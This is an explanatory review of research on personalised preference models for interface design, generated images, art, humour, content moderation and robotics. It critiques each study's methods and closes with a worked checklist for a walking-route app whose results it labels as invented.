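*DesignPref* shows that people with some design training often disagree about which screen is better. It also gives some evidence that a weak scorer learns more about one person from that person's labels than from other people's votes on the same screens. It doesn't rule out a pooled model doing better than 57.5%, or show how few labels a personal model needs.

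### A better shared model, and eight questions

The 2026 paper built a better shared model. The model judges a new pair of screens by finding the 100 most similar pairs in the data and combining other people's votes on them. With no information about the user, it was 61.1% accurate, compared with 56.5% for the original UIClip. That is higher than the 60.2% personal models had reached with 360 labels each, although the two papers may have used different test pairs.

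The method then asks a new user to make eight comparisons, chosen to show which earlier participants that person resembles, and gives those participants' votes more weight. The user's own answers raised accuracy by about 1 point, to 62.1%, after other people's votes had added nearly 5 points to the original model's accuracy.

Peng and colleagues also tried the whole system on 12 new users. Each wrote a description of the interfaces they liked and made the eight comparisons. For each of 20 screens, GPT-5.2 generated 16 versions using the description, and the preference model picked one. Users compared that version with three alternatives without knowing which was which:

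| How the system produced the screen | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Written description, preference model picks | 60.4% |
| Written description, a language model picks | 50.9% |
| Written description, no picking | 47.5% |
| No information about the user | 41.3% |

The preference model picked better screens than a language model that had read the user's description, though it won on only 12 of the 20 screens when results were combined across users. The trial didn't include the same preference model with equal weight on everybody's votes. Since the eight answers had added only 1 point in the earlier test, much of the advantage may have come from being better at judging design in general. Testing that version, and one using another participant's answers, would have separated this from the effect of personalisation.

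### Generated images

Pick-a-Pic is a public dataset in which people chose between AI-generated images, mostly from prompts they wrote themselves. Two studies of it give quite different impressions of how much personalisation can add.

Chen and colleagues used this dataset to test PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of prototypes. PAL picked the preferred image 70.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a much larger model that was trained on the same version of the dataset and gives all users the same scores. But they report that PAL beats earlier models even with a single prototype, which also gives all users the same scores, so the improvement is not evidence for personalisation. They suspect that the dataset contains few differences between users to learn, partly because a few people supplied much of it.

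To give PAL a difference between users to find, the researchers tinted some of the images red or blue and created one group of users who preferred red and another who preferred blue. When the data had equal numbers of tinted and original pairs, PAL was 95.2% accurate and a shared model was 75.4%. This confirms that PAL can learn a strong difference between users when one exists. The result doesn't measure how much real users differ, because the researchers created the difference.

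*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain among 631 Pick-a-Pic users. The researchers scored each image on 50 visual features and compared one set of weights for everyone with separate weights for each user. Shared weights predicted 69.5% of held-out choices, and individual weights predicted 77.1%. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points whether users had supplied a dozen training choices or more than 60. When the researchers kept the features fixed instead of adjusting them along with the weights, the scores were 65.9% and 74.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on that adjustment.

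This comparison is much better controlled than the one between PAL and PickScore, because both versions use the same kind of model and data. It covers only people who had made at least 61 choices, whose tastes may be clearer than those of casual users. Pick-a-Pic's website kept the chosen image on the screen and replaced the rejected one, so consecutive comparisons could share an image. If comparisons from the same prompt were in both the training and test data, the individual weights could have been fitted to images that reappeared in the test, which could have improved their results. Testing only on prompts left out of training would rule this out.

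Bai and colleagues then used the individual rewards to guide an image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and the method adjusts the starting noise to raise the user's predicted reward. The resulting images beat ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons, versus 55.7% for images made by adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt. Scores for general image quality barely changed, which suggests that the method did more than make prettier pictures. However, the users never saw the images. GPT-5.5 judged them from a profile it had inferred from ten of each user's choices.

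In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,000 generated images from real users, with 15 people rating each image, and used them to train a predictor called PAMELA. For new users, it ranked pairs of images correctly 66.3% of the time. The best existing shared model scored 64.3%, but it had not been trained on these ratings. A fair comparison would train PAMELA without information about the users and test it on the same people.

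PAMELA was also tested on pairs of images that different people ranked in opposite orders. It was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new users. The paper treats 50% as the score of any model that ignores the user, but this is correct only if the opposing choices are evenly split. If ten people prefer one image and five prefer the other, a shared model that picks the majority's favourite is right 67% of the time.

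Their trial of generated images is more convincing because it included images personalised for somebody else. A language model repeatedly rewrote each prompt, and PAMELA picked the version whose image it expected a particular person to like. Six people from the training data then compared the images without knowing how the researchers had made them. The scores are on the Elo scale used for chess players:

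| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant | 1038 |
| Original | 1016 |
| Optimised with the shared model HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with the shared model Q-Align | 922 |

Images optimised for the person judging them led the originals by 49 points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Images optimised for other people led by 22 points, so slightly less than half of the improvement came from changes that suited people in general. The remaining 27 points came from matching the image to the right person, and correspond to winning 54% of comparisons against an image made for somebody else. Only six people took part, so the result may not hold for a wider public, but it suggests that a system can learn personal taste and change a picture to suit it.

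### The same art with different people

These studies differ in their methods as well as their subjects, so comparing their gains doesn't reveal where tastes vary most. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* applies one method to many kinds of rating. Its pooled model predicts the same ratings for everyone, and its individual model lets each person put more or less weight on shared features. The figures are correlations between predicted and actual ratings:

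| What people rated | People | Ratings used to fit each person | Pooled | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 551 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Artworks from the same collection, other raters | 129 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Jokes | 5,517 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 2,501 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Photographs | 55 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Smells | 55 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Artworks gave the largest gain, but only with one group of raters. The gain was about a quarter as large for the second group, university students in Japan and China who rated works from the same collection. The first group's gain was still 0.09 when it was cut to a similar number of people and ratings, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. Culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale might. A developer therefore can't assume that personalisation for art will bring the same gain with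 every group of users.

Jokes had the lowest pooled score in the table, but personal data improved predictions for them only half as much as for the first group's artworks. Again, poor pooled predictions don't guarantee that personal data will help much.

People mostly valued the same qualities in faces but disagreed about how much each one mattered. For art, 28% of the first group had the opposite preference from the average on the main dimension of taste, which ran from abstract to figurative. A pooled model would recommend the wrong kind of painting to those people. A personal model therefore needs to be able to reverse shared preferences as well as reweight them, which may be difficult with methods that allow only positive weights on shared scores. Allowing reversals raised the correlation for artworks from 0.55 to 0.58.

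### Humour

Bielaniewicz and Kazienko (2023), in *From Generalized Laughter to Personalized Chuckles*, tested models on five datasets that record who found each text funny. They report that training a personalised model on all five datasets instead of one raised macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to funny and unfunny items, by up to about 35 points. Both versions use the rater's identity, so the gain measures the value of the extra data. The largest gain was on a set of edited headlines judged by only five people, where the single-dataset model's results also varied a lot between runs.

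Bielaniewicz and Kazienko report one result that bears on pooling. On a set of Polish comments, adding the other datasets helped every model that received the rater's identity and hurt the model that saw only the text. They suggest that conflicting judgments acted as noise for the text-only model, and that it also handled the added English and Spanish poorly.

Identifying the rater can improve these scores without capturing anyone's sense of humour. One of the models adjusts its predictions using each person's average rating. If Karl calls nearly everything funny, the model will predict his ratings well, but it can't predict which of two jokes he prefers. Preference comparisons avoid this problem, because a habit of giving high ratings affects both jokes equally.

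*Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a test that removes this advantage. A model is given two people and the word each found funniest, and has to match the words to the people. The test uses only cases where neither person had picked the other's word in the first round. A shared ranking of words can't help, so a model can do better than 50% only by using information about each person.

The paper reports that 60% of pairs of people met the condition, and takes this as a sign that senses of humour differ significantly. But people could pick only some of the 216 words. If each person picked a sixth of them at random, two people would meet the condition $(5/6)^2$, or 69%, of the time. The 60% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of different tastes.

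Some work in this area borrows the idea of personalised alignment without testing it on people. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) cites research on adapting language models to users as background. In its experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 predicts which of two joke endings GPT-4o will prefer, only in cases where the two models reliably disagree. Claude's own favourite matched GPT-4o's 0.7% of the time. Its prediction accuracy rose to 72.8% when it saw GPT-4o's earlier choices and to 82.3% when it also saw the reasons for them.

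Claude clearly used the examples, but it may not have learned much about GPT-4o's sense of humour. Every example and test had only two endings, and the two models always disagreed about which was better. Claude could therefore have been right 99.3% of the time by always choosing the ending it liked less. Including cases where the models agreed would have made this shortcut useless.

### Offensive language and robots

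People disagree about whether a comment is offensive, but a website usually has to make one decision for all its readers. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. A moderator then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example how many members should belong to a group that the comment targets, and the system combines the predicted ratings of matching annotators into one decision.

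The model predicted individual annotators better than one trained on pooled labels. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but it doesn't show which decision is right. A reader who disagrees with the jury still sees the same decision as everyone else, unless the website lets people set their own filters.

Other annotator-level models give each annotator a separate output on top of a shared network. Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested such a model in 2022 on seven tasks involving hate speech and emotion. It predicted the majority's label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. Keeping individual judgments can help even when the system must give one label for everyone.

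In robotics, the main evidence comes from Poddar and colleagues, who tested variational preference learning on simulated control tasks as well as on text. The simulated users differed in where they wanted a robot to go or put household objects. A robot that inferred the user's type from a few comparisons completed these tasks more often than one trained on a pooled reward.

If half of users keep cups in the kitchen and half in the dining room, a robot needs a personal reward to choose the right room for each user. These experiments establish that such a reward can change what a robot does. But the users were simulated, so the results don't show how many comparisons a real household would have to make, or how often its members would agree.

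### A checklist for a new domain

A developer can answer most of the important questions before building a personalised system. Suppose a company makes an app that plans walking routes. Ruth likes quiet streets, while Karl wants the fastest way. The company asks 40 users to judge the same 100 pairs of routes, then asks them again three weeks later. All the results below are invented:

| Question | What to measure | Result for walking routes |
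|---|---|---|
| Can each user get a different result? | Whether the product serves people separately | Yes |
| Do users disagree? | How often two users pick the same route | 66% |
| Are their choices stable? | How often a user repeats a choice | 80% |
| How good could a shared model be? | Majority-vote accuracy, leaving out the user's own vote | 74% |
| How good is the current shared model? | Accuracy on the same pairs | 65% |
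| Do a few answers help a new user? | Accuracy before and after ten comparisons | 71% and 75%, after improving the shared model |
| Is the improvement personal? | Accuracy with another user's ten answers | 70% |
| Can the system act on it? | How often the personal and shared models pick different routes | 30% of requests |
| Do users prefer the result? | Blind choices where the two routes differ | 60% prefer the personal one |

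The repeat rate of 80% puts the best personalised accuracy between 80% and 89%. A perfect shared model would reach about 74%, so the room for personalisation is roughly 6 to 15 points. That is enough to justify continuing, but the current shared model is 9 points below its limit, so the company should improve it first. It adds data on traffic noise and hills, which raises accuracy from 65% to 71%. If the company had skipped this step, it might have credited personalisation with improvements that a better shared model could have given every user.

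Ten comparisons from a new user raise accuracy to 75%. Using somebody else's answers lowers it to 70%, so the gain depends on the answers being the user's own. Five comparisons would still be worth testing, since every question takes up a new user's time.

The effect on the product is smaller than the gain in accuracy suggests. Many journeys have only one sensible route, and the two models pick the same route for 70 requests out of 100. Of the remaining 30, users prefer the personal route 18 times and the shared route 12 times, a net gain of 6 requests per 100. The company should check whether most of the 12 requests where users prefer the shared route come from a minority of users, such as wheelchair users.

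Some rules apply to every user. Even if Karl likes fast routes, the app shouldn't send him along a closed path or across a motorway. Within those limits, the company could skip the ten opening questions and give new users the shared route. When the models produce different routes for a later request, the app could show both and let the user choose, which would also give the company another comparison to learn from.
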